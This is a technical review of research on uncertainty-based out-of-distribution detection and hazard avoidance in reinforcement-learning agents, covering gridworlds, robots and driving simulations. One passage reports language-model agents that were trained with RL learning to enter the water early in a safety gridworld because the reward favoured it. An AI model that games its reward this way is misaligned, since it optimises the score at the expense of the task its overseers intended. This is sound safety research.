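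*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) is an early comparison of dropout and ensembles. The agent used deep Q-learning on a board of 12 by 4 squares. In training it started in the left half and had to reach a goal in the right half, and the test swapped the two sides. Each ensemble had ten outputs that shared their hidden layers, and each experience trained about two of the ten.

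Over 10,000 training episodes, the ensembles' uncertainty fell on the familiar board and stayed higher on the mirrored one. Adding a fixed random network widened the gap. With dropout, uncertainty was sometimes higher on the mirrored board early in training, but it later became higher on the familiar board. A variant that learned its own dropout rates did no better. The study reports average uncertainty but no false-alarm rate. The mirrored board was also a much larger change than one pedestrian appearing on a green light.

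Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, trained an ensemble of critics, networks that estimate action values, to disagree when conditions change. The critics trained on simulated runs under normal conditions, and an extra training term pushed each one away from its usual target on runs with altered conditions, such as a heavier body. In a simulated four-legged robot, the variance of the critics' estimates separated familiar masses from unfamiliar ones at every stage of training. Two of the earlier ensemble methods didn't separate them, and two others did so only at some stages.

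They then applied the method to a real four-legged robot, ANYmal-D. The first controller was trained with added mass ranging from −1 to +1 kilogram. It walked stably in simulation, but critic variance on ten recorded runs of the real robot exceeded the threshold, so they didn't deploy it. After they widened the range to ±3 kilograms and trained further, the variance fell below the new threshold. They also widened the range of ground friction until the controller passed the same check. The robot then carried a 3-kilogram load over concrete, carpet and terrazzo without failing.

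This supports using critic variance as a check before deployment, but it is weaker evidence that critic variance can detect a sudden hazard. The designers chose to vary mass and friction, and the critics learned to disagree about those. Every friction change in the simulated benchmarks was an increase, so none of them tested a slippery floor. Danesh and colleagues also concede that critics can agree by coincidence in situations they weren't trained on, or all converge on the same biased estimate.

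The paper shows detection in plots but doesn't give false-alarm rates. One passage sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of the variances in familiar runs, which would flag 95 percent of those runs. Another passage describes a 95 percent limit, presumably the intended one, which would flag about 5 percent.

### Are Bayesian networks detectors by nature?

Ensembles and dropout only approximate Bayesian inference, so their failures might come from the approximation. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) tested this in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* by studying infinitely wide networks, for which exact inference is possible. With common network designs, the uncertainty did not reflect where the training data lay, so it was a poor guide to whether an input was unfamiliar. They found consistent results in networks of ordinary size, using an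 approximation much more accurate than dropout.

The cause is the prior. A network's design implies beliefs about which inputs should have similar outputs, and these beliefs determine where uncertainty stays low. A follow-up paper, *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021), argues that there may be a trade-off between generalising well and detecting unfamiliar inputs. The car that treats all green lights alike generalises well but is confident about the jaywalker. One that treats every combination separately is uncertain about the jaywalker, but also about many harmless situations.

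*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) addresses the related risk that averaging over a Bayesian posterior can go wrong when the inputs change. Suppose the car has an input for "tree on the road" that is always 0 in training. The data don't constrain its weight, so the posterior keeps the prior's full range of values. When a tree appears, each sampled network adds a different random amount to its estimate. The samples then disagree, which helps detect the hazard, but each individual estimate gets worse.

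Some evidence favors Bayesian networks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compared five Bayesian detection scores with four ordinary ones on two standard image collections. With 5,000 or fewer training images, the Bayesian scores outperformed their ordinary counterparts. This is compatible with the other results because a Bayesian network can beat an ordinary one and still be unreliable, and its advantage may be largest when data are scarce. All these studies concern neural networks in general or image classifiers, and none measured the uncertainty of action values at a hazard.

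### Changes that the image doesn't show

A hazard can also change what actions do without changing how anything looks. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, trained an agent in a gridworld where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They then made one version where the door no longer opened and another where the agent couldn't pick up the key, both with the same image as before.

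A standard detector that measures how badly a network reconstructs the current image missed these changes entirely. Zollicoffer and colleagues' detector measures how much the current image changes the world model's estimate of the state from what the model predicted using the history. It raises an alarm when this change exceeds a limit computed from the model itself, so nobody has to set a threshold. In the unchanged world, its false-alarm rate was at most 0.0001 percent.

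They evaluated the detectors by AUC (also called AUROC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen step from the changed world a higher score than a randomly chosen normal step. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Their detector's AUC was 0.94 for the broken door but only 0.78 for the key.

### Novelty is not danger

Some changes in the same experiment made the agent's task easier. Removing the door scored 0.94 and an empty room with only a goal scored 0.81. Both scored higher than a key that the agent couldn't pick up, which made the task impossible. At its own limit, the detector flagged 95 percent of the novel steps in the empty room, 66 percent with the immovable key and 14 percent with the missing door. Neither the scores nor the flagging rates matched how much harm each change did.

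Uncertainty estimates should be expected to rise with unfamiliarity, whether or not there is danger, because none of their formulas includes harm. An unusual billboard beside a crossing could raise an ensemble's variance as much as a pedestrian would. A pedestrian crossing on a red light may be dangerous but entirely familiar, in which case the variance could stay low.

Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, therefore estimate danger and uncertainty separately. Their system learns from recorded failures to predict the risk of a future safety violation. The same network also outputs three numbers, ν, α and β, from which it computes its epistemic uncertainty:

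uncertainty = β / [ν(α − 1)]

Here ν is the strength of the evidence. With α = 2 and β = 1, raising ν from 1 to 10 lowers the uncertainty from 1 to 0.1. But ν is a network's prediction, not a count of experiences, so it could be wrong in a new situation. In one check, the uncertainty fell as intended when the network was trained on 10, 50 and then 100 percent of 200 recorded runs.

The system was tested on robot arms that had to pull a block from a stack, put a nut on a peg or plug in a USB connector. The first two tasks were simulated and the third used a real robot. An alarm went off if either the risk or the uncertainty passed its threshold. The table shows results after the appearance or layout of each task was changed.

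| Task, changed conditions | Unsafe runs caught, risk only | False alarms, risk only | Unsafe runs caught, both signals | False alarms, both signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 61% | 28% | 73% | 12% |
| Nut | 38% | 46% | 48% | 17% |
| USB connector | 54% | 36% | 57% | 9% |

Using both signals was better on every task, but it still missed 27 to 52 percent of the unsafe runs, compared with 8 to 34 percent in familiar conditions.

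The uncertainty signal alone can't explain the drop in false alarms, because adding a second reason to raise the alarm can't make it go off less often. The two versions must also have differed in their risk thresholds or trained networks, so the table doesn't isolate the signal's effect.

Shithil and Liu also used risk and uncertainty, separately and together, to decide when a recovery controller should take over. Across the three tasks, using both led to 23.5 percent fewer unsafe events than risk alone and 31.1 percent fewer than uncertainty alone. Uncertainty alone therefore allowed about 11 percent more unsafe events than risk alone, as we would expect if many unfamiliar situations are harmless.

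### Scores that rise without a fault

A detector can look good just because its score rises during every run. Suppose a fault begins a third of the way through a simulated moon landing. If prediction errors normally increase as the lander touches down, they will be higher after the fault than before it even if the fault has no effect.

Mittag and colleagues remove this drift by comparing each score with one from a clean run at the same time step. They tested eight detectors on a DQN that lands a simulated spacecraft. One detector, which measures how far trajectories diverge, scored 0.901 when they compared the periods before and after the fault, but only 0.539 when they compared the same time steps, which is barely better than guessing.

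In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the same three researchers later extended the comparison to 15 detectors and six environments, with ten separately trained agents in each. They report that when they did not compare scores at matched times, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to find faults in fault-free runs. In a pilot without matching, giving a detector the agent's actions also seemed to improve its score by 0.09, but the improvement fell to 0.01 in the matched comparison.

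The paper's own detector, ACTI, learns how states normally follow one another, corrects for the time step and averages its score over up to 20 steps. The false-alarm figures below are for each detector at a threshold low enough to catch 95 percent of the faulty steps.

| Signal | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Average delay, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| Prediction error (PEDM) | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
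| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| Rarity of the state (KDE) | 0.715 | 60.8% | 47.2 |

ACTI's ensemble predicts the next state, so the result may not apply to ensembles of value networks. ACTI also compares its forward predictions with backward ones, but a version without the backward model did about as well and raised the alarm slightly sooner, and the researchers recommend this simpler version.

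These averages cover only four faults: noisy sensors, sensors that drop to zero, a sudden shift in all readings and a stuck control. The other five didn't meet the study's conditions in every environment, and some of them are much harder to detect. In the earlier benchmark, the best detector for delayed observations had an AUROC of 0.697 and a false-alarm rate of 85 percent at 95 percent detection. For a change in the dynamics that applied only when the lander fired its main engine, the best AUROC was 0.636, with a false-alarm rate of 88 percent.

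One of the five resembles the jaywalker because it combines familiar values in unfamiliar ways. It shuffles some of the lander's readings over time, so each reading is plausible but they no longer fit together. PEDM and ACTI, which check whether each state follows from the last, scored 0.93 and 0.96, while ensemble disagreement scored 0.67 and the rarity of the state 0.65. PEDM and ACTI also had an easier task than they would in the car, because the shuffling disrupted the sequence repeatedly, whereas a pedestrian steps out once.

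Even with the best false-alarm rate, most alarms would be false when hazards are rare. Suppose a jaywalker is present in 100 of every 100,000 time steps. A detector with ACTI's figures would catch 95 of those steps and raise about 12,800 false alarms, so fewer than 1 percent of its alarms would be real. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more jaywalkers. For the delays in the table, the researchers set thresholds that gave alarms on about 5 percent of clean steps. If the steps were independent, about half of all 14-step drives would have at least one false alarm.

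At medium severity, averaging over 20 steps raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but lengthened its average delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Both delays are longer than the one step between the pedestrian appearing and the Q-learning car hitting them.

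## What do gridworld and simple game tests show?

Gridworlds and simple games test directly whether an agent avoids the crash, which a detector's score doesn't show. Researchers train an agent, change the world and record what it does. In most of these tests the danger is familiar; for example, the agent has already lost points for touching lava and now finds lava in a different place. Agents failed many of these tests even though their training had penalized the danger.

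### Lava that moves by one cell

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test worlds. In one, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into a lake of lava. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, stepping into lava loses 50 and ends the run, and every step loses 1. A run lasts at most 100 steps. Training always uses the same layout, and the test shifts the "bridge" over the lava up or down by one cell.

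The team trained two agents for a million steps each: Rainbow, an improved DQN, and A2C, a policy-learning method like PPO. On the shifted layout, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C averaged −78.5. These averages may overstate how well the agents did, because the team dropped the worst quarter of each agent's 20 training runs.

A public summary by DeepMind (2017), where the team worked, describes the agent as running straight into the lava, but some agents instead bumped into the same wall for the whole run. That scores −100, while a successful run scores about 40. If no failed run scored below −100, at most about 20 percent of Rainbow's runs and 15 percent of A2C's reached the goal. The average scores don't show how many of the failed runs ended in lava. An agent that walked into the lava on its second move every time would have averaged −52, which is better than both Rainbow and A2C.

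Both agents received a map of the whole grid, including the lava, so they had the information they needed. But the lava never moved in training, so an agent could score perfectly by learning which way to go from each position, without using the lava cells on the map. The car with three weights had the same ambiguity, because its training couldn't separate the effect of the light from that of the pedestrian. Leike and colleagues deliberately used a single training layout, since training on many would have made the shifted one much less surprising.

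The tests suggest two kinds of solution. An agent could detect where the lava is and steer around it, or it could take the path that stays furthest from the lava in training. The second agent might survive a one-cell shift in the lava without detecting it, much as Hao's robot arm coped with larger pillars after learning to keep its distance.

### The same lava world with language models

Rainbow and A2C are old agents, but more recent work has applied the test to language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the gridworlds into text and gave them to four models with no training on the task. The prompt contained the grid, the agent's symbol and the four possible moves, but did not explain the goal or the lava. Each run lasted at most 50 steps.

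| Model | Average score in the shifted lava world | Runs that reached the goal (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −34.9 | about a fifth |
| GPT-5-mini | −34.1 | about a fifth |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −54.7 | almost none |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −6.5 | about half |

The estimates in the last column assume that a success earns 40 points and a failure loses 55, which matches two runs that the paper describes in detail. The scores aren't directly comparable with Rainbow's, because an agent that goes nowhere for 50 steps loses 50 points instead of 100. All four models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

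The cause of failure also seems to be different. These models recognised the lava, but in one run GPT-5-mini miscounted columns as it walked along below it, concluded that it was under the safe gap, and moved up while still under a lava cell. The models also hadn't learned a path in the original layout, so the "shifted" world was simply a new puzzle for them. Their scores reflect spatial reasoning more than how a learned habit fares when the world changes.

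Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning. Before training, three of them averaged almost exactly −52, the score for stepping into lava on the second move. Training raised the scores at every size, and scores in separate validation runs also rose. Çağatan and Zhao call this their clearest success, but they don't say whether the validation layouts differed from the training layouts. If the layouts were the same, the models learned to handle layouts they had practised on, a much easier task than the one Rainbow failed.

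### A thousand grids are not enough

An agent that trains on many layouts can't rely on memorised positions. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested how many layouts it needs in *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. Each grid was 5 by 5 cells, with one lava cell and one goal in varying places. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 for reaching lava and got 0 if it reached neither within 50 steps. In one version it saw the whole grid, and in a harder one it uncovered the grid through a 3-by-3 window as it moved.

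Researchers trained agents on up to 1,000 grids, then tested them on new grids with learning switched off. If only the positions of the agent, the goal and the lava vary, there are 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 possible grids, so the largest training set covered about 7 percent of them.

In gridworld tests by Kenton and colleagues, a plain DQN became almost perfect on its 1,000 training grids but still walked into lava on some of the new ones. They plot their results as curves, and the axis for lava deaths runs to 9 percent in the harder version and 12 percent in the version with the full view. The axis for solved grids in the harder version runs from 25 to 75 percent. Most failures were therefore probably timeouts, which they count as acceptable failures, whereas they count lava deaths as unacceptable.

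The tested changes to the DQN included an ensemble of nine separately trained networks, which takes the action with the highest average value. They also included a "blocker", a classifier trained on recorded steps to predict which moves lead into lava. If the blocker rates the DQN's chosen move as too dangerous, it checks the move with the next highest value. If no move is acceptable, the run ends.

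Both changes reduced lava deaths, including when there were few training grids, but neither eliminated them. With more than 100 training grids, the agent with the blocker solved fewer new grids than the plain DQN, possibly because the blocker also rejected safe moves. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier research that achieved perfect generalisation in similar gridworlds, but with 10,000 training grids.

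The ensemble succeeded by averaging its networks' value estimates. It never measured how much they disagreed, so its success doesn't show that uncertainty makes an agent cautious. In one grid, one of the nine networks rated the move into lava highest, but the average did not. For example, if eight networks value that move at −0.9 and the ninth values it at +0.8, the average is −0.71, so the agent goes elsewhere. Averaging removes mistakes that the networks don't share, so it would not have helped the ensemble of three-weight cars, whose members all made the same mistake about the jaywalker.

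### When the fatal move comes early

A longer version of the paper, also titled *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), added tests of PPO agents in the video game CoinRun, where similar changes did not significantly reduce catastrophes.

The difference comes from when the agent makes the fatal move. In the grids, it is the last move before death, and any other move would have saved the agent. In CoinRun, the agent makes a bad jump and dies several steps later. The blocker learns from the step just before each catastrophe, when the agent is already in the air and no action will help. To prevent the death, it would have to block the jump, which looks harmless at the time.

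Disagreement between the networks still helped predict a catastrophe one step ahead. A one-step warning is too late for an agent in mid-air, though it would be just in time for the slow car in the jaywalker test.

### Obstacles the agent can't observe

Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a small grid and then changed the grid in a way the agent could not observe, because its state was only its own coordinates. Dyna-Q is Q-learning with a simple model, in which the agent remembers what its actions led to and uses these memories as extra practice. The researchers either placed obstacles across the learned path or closed a gate that had always been open and reopened it at the third time step.

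The plain agent followed its old path and collided with the obstacle in both worlds. As with the car and the fallen tree, its coordinates were the same with or without the obstacle, so it had little basis for acting differently. Having a model didn't help because the model still described the training world.

The researchers therefore added a "shield", a separate program that identifies unsafe cells and replaces dangerous actions. The simplest shield makes the agent stop instead. Their own version checks the agent's planned path several steps ahead. If the path is unsafe, the shield simulates alternatives using the agent's model, updates a temporary copy of the Q-values and uses them to pick a new action. The table gives the number of steps each agent took, divided by the smallest number possible.

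| Agent | Obstacles across the path | Gate closed at first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Dyna-Q | Collides | Collides |
| Shield that only stops | Never arrives | 1.00 |
| Shield with no look-ahead | Never arrives | 1.07 |
| Shield looking one step ahead | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Shield looking two steps ahead | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Dyna-Q retrained in the changed world | 1.00 | 1.35 |

Stopping worked perfectly at the gate because the gate opened. The jaywalker test is similar, since the pedestrian eventually clears the road. The obstacles didn't move, so stopping failed there and the agent needed some planning to finish the journey. Looking one step ahead was enough, although each step took about 1.15 seconds to compute, compared with 0.72 for the retrained agent.

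These results don't show that an agent can discover a new danger for itself. The shield prevented every collision because Jin and colleagues assumed that the locations of the unsafe cells were known in advance. Moving dangers would be harder to avoid. Jin and colleagues point out that an obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, more than half of their grid. A shield that treated all of those cells as unsafe would leave the agent with few places to go.

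### Dangers that training never penalised

An agent that lost points for touching lava in training can, in principle, recognise lava anywhere, and the test measures whether what it learned transfers. If training never penalised the danger, the agent has no such knowledge to transfer. Few gridworlds test this second case, but Lavaland does, because lava first appears after training. The jaywalker example falls between the two cases, because training penalised the car for hitting pedestrians, but only at red lights.

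Encountering a hazard in training doesn't teach an agent to avoid it if the reward favors entering it. In another of the safety gridworlds, the agent has to cross an island without entering the water, which ends the run. Çağatan and Zhao's smaller models learned to head for the water. The agent lost a point for every step, so entering the water quickly lost fewer points than wandering around, and training reinforced it. Only the largest model learned to reach the goal, and it did so in only one of its training runs.

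### Surviving the first time, or learning from it

Some tests let the agent continue to learn after the change, as Sajid and colleagues did in FrozenLake. A high score in such a test can hide early failures, since an agent that fails its first 15 runs after a change and succeeds in the next 135 has a success rate of 90 percent. In Leike and colleagues' version, Rainbow and A2C both learned to cross the island, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning, and the first step would have ruined a real robot that isn't waterproof.

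*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) introduced a gridworld, LavaGrid, to test the second question, whether an agent can avoid making the same mistake twice. Most runs contain no lava. When lava appears, 94 percent of it is a common type, 5 percent is a scarcer one and 1 percent is very rare. The designers hid the lava from the agent so that an accident on one tile would teach it nothing about the next, just as learning to avoid a dog in the road doesn't teach a driver about ice. An agent can therefore do well only by remembering its accidents, and its first step onto a given lava tile is a matter of luck.

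Wibowo and colleagues also let their agents keep learning. They trained DQN, A2C and PPO agents in a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and a goal, changed one thing at episode 250, and continued training until episode 400. The agents saw only the cells around them. An agent that hit an obstacle lost points but stayed where it was. The table shows average success rates over five runs, for the last 50 episodes before the change and the 150 after it.

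| Condition | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 95.8% | 81.3% | 73.3% |
| Obstacles start to move | 80.4% | 58.5% | 45.8% |
| Agent starts from a different side | 55.3% | 72.4% | 59.3% |
| View shifts by one cell | 44.0% | 55.6% | 75.6% |
| Reward values change | 74.7% | 62.6% | 67.9% |
| Agent rounds its action scores | 86.7% | 82.0% | 80.7% |

No agent was the most robust overall. The DQN coped best with moving obstacles, the tested change closest to a new hazard, and PPO coped worst. When the view shifted, the order reversed. Results varied a lot between runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The DQN also did badly when the only change was the side of the grid it started from.

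These averages are little guide to the first encounter. Wibowo and colleagues report that separately, as the change in success rate between the last episode before the shift and the first one after it. These changes look small because each success rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, so a single failure can lower it by at most 2 percentage points. When the DQN started from a different side, its success rate fell by an average of 2 points over five runs, which is possible only if it failed its first episode after the change in all five. With moving obstacles, the drop was 0.8 points, a net loss of two successes in five first attempts.

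## What do driving simulations show about collisions?

An agent in a gridworld can often avoid a hazard by changing a single move, but a vehicle at speed needs distance to stop, so a warning helps only if it comes early enough. In two driving simulation studies from 2020, Carl-Johan Hoel of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and his colleagues compared a DQN with a Bayesian ensemble in traffic that neither had encountered in training. Like the DQN, the ensemble gave its highest values to actions that would have caused a crash. It avoided collisions only when a separate rule stopped it from taking actions with uncertain values.

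### A rule for rejecting uncertain actions

In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) trained ten networks with the randomised priors of BootDQN+Prior. They measured an action's uncertainty by its relative spread, the standard deviation of the ten networks' values for that action divided by their mean.

After training, the agent rejects every action whose relative spread is above a threshold and takes the remaining action with the highest mean value. If no action remains, it takes a fallback action. On the highway, the threshold was 0.02 and the fallback was to stay in lane and brake at 4 m/s².

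Suppose overtaking has a mean value of 60 with a standard deviation of 1.8, and gentle braking has a mean of 50 with a standard deviation of 0.75. Their relative spreads (standard deviation divided by mean) are 0.03 and 0.015. The agent rejects overtaking because its relative spread is above the limit of 0.02, and brakes gently instead. Without the limit, it would overtake because that action has the higher mean. If every action were above the limit, it would brake hard.

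The team chose the threshold by watching the agent in ordinary traffic, where the relative spread of its chosen actions settled at about 0.01. The rule applies only after training, when disagreement between the networks makes the agent more cautious. During training, the agent followed one randomly chosen network in each run, an approximate form of Thompson sampling, so disagreement made it explore.

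### Stopped, speeding and oncoming vehicles

Each agent drove a 16-metre truck and trailer on a simulated three-lane, one-way highway. It shared the road with 25 cars whose preferred speeds ranged from 15 to 35 m/s (54 to 126 km/h). The truck could reach 25 m/s, and its sensors reached 200 metres. Both agents learned to complete 100 ordinary test runs without a collision, although the DQN still crashed occasionally later in training.

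Hoel and colleagues then put a stopped vehicle 300 metres ahead of the truck, with slow traffic blocking the next lane. The DQN braked too late and hit it. While the truck was still far away, the ensemble gave its highest value to keeping the same speed, which would also have led to a collision. But as soon as the stopped vehicle came within sensor range, the relative spread rose above 0.02, and the truck braked hard enough to avoid it.

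After the warning, the agent had almost five seconds in which it could start braking hard and still stop in time, because stopping from 25 m/s at 4 m/s² takes about 78 metres. The truck's only other braking action, at 1 m/s², would have taken more than 300 metres, which was too far.

In another demonstration, the truck was behind a slow vehicle while a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 m/s (198 km/h). The DQN changed lanes in front of the car, which couldn't brake in time. The ensemble also gave changing lanes the highest estimated value, but the relative spread of its estimates was above 0.025. Staying in lane and braking gently had a relative spread of about 0.015, so the ensemble agent did that until the car had passed and then changed lanes, without using the fallback.

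When the team added oncoming vehicles, the relative spread was consistently above 0.2, ten times the threshold. The team reported no collision results for these cases. A spread that high would trigger hard braking, but braking alone can't prevent a collision with a vehicle that keeps coming in the same lane.

The stopped and speeding vehicles were each shown in only one demonstration, and both should be fairly easy to detect. The networks receive each vehicle's speed relative to the truck, divided by 20. With the truck at 25 m/s, this input is −0.5 for a car at 15 m/s and 0.5 for a car at 35 m/s, but −1.25 for a stopped vehicle and 1.5 for the speeding car. These last two values are outside the training range, where the outputs of ReLU networks with different fixed parts tend to diverge. The jaywalker is harder to detect because it is a new combination of familiar values.

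### Faster cross traffic

In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) applied the same method to a car crossing an intersection. The car could cross, give way or follow one of up to four other vehicles. In training, the other vehicles had preferred speeds of 8 to 12 m/s, and three quarters of them kept driving regardless of what the car did. The fallback was to give way with stronger braking than usual. In ordinary tests, 99 percent of the relative spreads were below 0.15, so the team set the threshold at 0.2.

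Without the rule, the ensemble occasionally crashed in ordinary traffic, but it had no collisions in the 100 ordinary test runs once the rule was switched on. In one run, the agent had originally braked too late, even though its uncertainty had risen well before the crash, and the rule made it brake in time. The ensemble could therefore also flag situations that were merely rare in training.

The team then repeated the test runs at traffic speeds from 10 to 20 m/s, with all other vehicles set to the same speed in each run. They plot the collision rates and state that the rule avoided most of the collisions. The agent used the fallback in more runs as the traffic got faster.

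In one run, a vehicle approached at 20 m/s. At that speed, a vehicle 40 metres away arrives in 2 seconds, compared with 3.3 seconds at 12 m/s. Both the DQN and the ensemble gave crossing the highest value, as if the car would get across first. With the rule off, the ensemble crashed. With it on, the car braked when the relative spread of every action passed 0.2, as it neared the last point where it could still stop.

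This is stronger evidence than the highway demonstrations because it compares the same trained networks with and without the rule. The networks' disagreement rose at the hazard in both cases, but the vehicle avoided the crash only when the rule made it brake in response.

The intersection study doesn't report how often the car reached the other side in the faster traffic, so the extent of the drawbacks of its caution is unclear. A car that waited until the 20-second time limit would count as having avoided a collision. The study also didn't test a DQN with a simpler safeguard, such as giving way to any vehicle travelling faster than 12 m/s.

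Dividing by the mean also makes the measure harder to interpret. On the highway, the truck earns up to 1 point per second, so values can approach 100. At the intersection, reaching the goal earns 1 point and a collision loses 1, so a risky action can have a mean near zero. With a standard deviation of 0.05, an action has a relative spread of 0.06 if its mean is 0.9, but 0.5 if its mean is 0.1. The rule would reject the second action even though the networks' estimates vary no more for it than for the first. The rule may therefore have prevented some collisions by rejecting actions with low expected values, as well as unfamiliar ones.

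Hoel and co-workers later developed Ensemble Quantile Networks, in which each network learns the whole distribution of returns, so that the ensemble estimates aleatoric uncertainty too. They tested the method at intersections where the car's view was partly blocked. Training can't remove the uncertainty about whether a vehicle is about to emerge from behind a blind corner, so the agent's caution there has to come from the aleatoric estimate. Using that estimate, the agent could trade speed against risk.

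### When other road users stop cooperating

A speeding vehicle changes a number that the networks receive directly. Unusual behaviour by a pedestrian may not, since each position and speed can look normal. An experiment from 2018 tested both kinds of change. Lütjens, Everett and How, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, trained a simulated robot to avoid one moving obstacle that stood in for a pedestrian. An ensemble of recurrent networks, which read a sequence of observations, predicted the probability of a collision for each possible movement. The networks also used dropout. The robot then chose the movement with the lowest cost:

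cost = λ_v × variance of the predictions + λ_c × mean collision probability + λ_g × time to the goal

The three λ values are weights. This formula has no threshold, so the robot keeps further away as its uncertainty grows. The comparison robot had the same design but a variance weight of zero.

In training, the obstacle also tried to avoid the robot. The team then degraded the robot's observations in four ways.

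| Condition | Average uncertainty | Effect on collisions |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 | Similar for both robots |
| Random noise added | 0.82 | Fewer with the variance term |
| Obstacle's velocity hidden | 1.37 | Fewer with the variance term |
| A fifth of observations missing | 1.93 | Similar for both robots |
| Obstacle's position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer with the variance term |

Higher uncertainty did not always prevent collisions. When observations were missing, uncertainty was more than five times its normal level, but the robots with and without the variance term collided about equally often. The robot without the term took longer to reach its goal.

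In the test most relevant to the jaywalker, the obstacle stopped trying to avoid the robot. The uncertainty did not rise significantly, so the robot got no useful warning that the obstacle would no longer give way. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may not have been new to the networks, because cooperative obstacles also move in straight lines when they are far away. They also suspect that dropout gave overconfident estimates.

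In *Fully Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp (2019) tried a different estimate on a similar task, using a network that stores a mean and a variance for every weight. They compared it with a dropout ensemble like the one from 2018, and again trained with a cooperative obstacle. At test time, the obstacle started from a random position and headed straight for its own goal. They ran 20 test episodes and repeated the whole process ten times.

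The Bayesian network had fewer collisions and left more room when passing the obstacle. Its average variance rose from 0.002 in training to 0.003 with the uncooperative obstacle, while the ensemble's stayed at 0.001. The authors attribute the safer behaviour to this better estimate of uncertainty.

The rise in variance seems too small to explain much of the difference. The cost function gave variance a weight of 200 and collision probability a weight of 25, so an increase of 0.001 in variance adds 0.2 to the cost, as much as an increase of 0.8 percentage points in the predicted probability of a collision. The Bayesian network also predicted better in familiar conditions, where it had no collisions, and this may account for more of its advantage. These figures are averages, so the variance could still have been higher for particular movements.

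Missing observations had a much larger effect. With the uncooperative obstacle and five observations removed, the Bayesian network's average variance was 0.039. The increase over training carries the same penalty as a rise of about 30 percentage points in collision probability. In both studies, the signal responded far more to faulty observations than to changes in the other party's behavior.

### Roads that the driver has never seen

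A driver can also use an ensemble without measuring its spread. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained several models to imitate a rule-based driver in one simulated town. These models learned from demonstrations instead of rewards. Each one scores a possible path by how likely the rule-based driver would be to choose it.

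Suppose three models score path A at −1, −2 and −10, and path B at −5, −5 and −6, where higher is better. Path A has the highest single score and the better average, but an agent that judges each path by its lowest score takes path B, because −6 is better than −10.

The team tested this and other ways of combining the scores by having the car drive through unusual turns, hills and roundabouts, none of which appeared in training. A run counted as a success only if the car reached its destination without a collision or traffic violation.

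| How the agent judged a path | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from one model | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Highest score from any model | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Average score | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Lowest score from any model | 87% | 88% | 42% |

At the roundabouts, judging each path by the lowest score from an ensemble of models succeeded seven times as often as judging it by the highest. Judging by the highest score did worse than using a single model, because one overconfident model was enough to select a bad path.

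Even the most cautious version failed at most roundabouts. Filos and colleagues therefore added a version that requests a demonstration from an expert driver when the models' outputs differ too much, and its success rate rose with more demonstrations. Infractions per kilometre alone would be misleading, because another system in the comparison had a lower rate at roundabouts than the cautious ensemble but completed only 8 percent of its runs there.

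### Avoiding the crash and finishing the journey

A fallback that can drive should leave fewer journeys unfinished than one that only brakes. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, used a rule-based driving program as the fallback for a car turning left across traffic. The car took its learned action only if that action's mean value was at least as high as that of the program's action, enough of the car's ten networks gave the learned action a higher value, and both actions had received enough training.

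The last condition was a count of training updates, which the networks' variance could not fully replace. In three example cases, the variance was 0.005 after 431 updates, 0.013 after 38 and 0.017 after none. The variance therefore hardly distinguished a little experience from none.

Zhou and colleagues counted both collisions and standing still for five seconds as failures. In tests of 1,000 attempts each, the combined system's success rate rose from 67.2 percent early in training to 94.8 percent at the end, and the system beat the rule-based program at every stage. But the junction was the same in training and testing, so the experiment shows that the combined system protects against inexperience and doesn't test how it handles a new hazard.

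More recently, in *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Polevoy, Capalongo and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated fixed-wing drone to fly between vertical cylinders, then added a horizontal bar across the room. The learned policy's success rate over 100 rooms fell from 81 to 46 percent. Coming within 0.6 metres of an obstacle counted as a failure, even without a collision.

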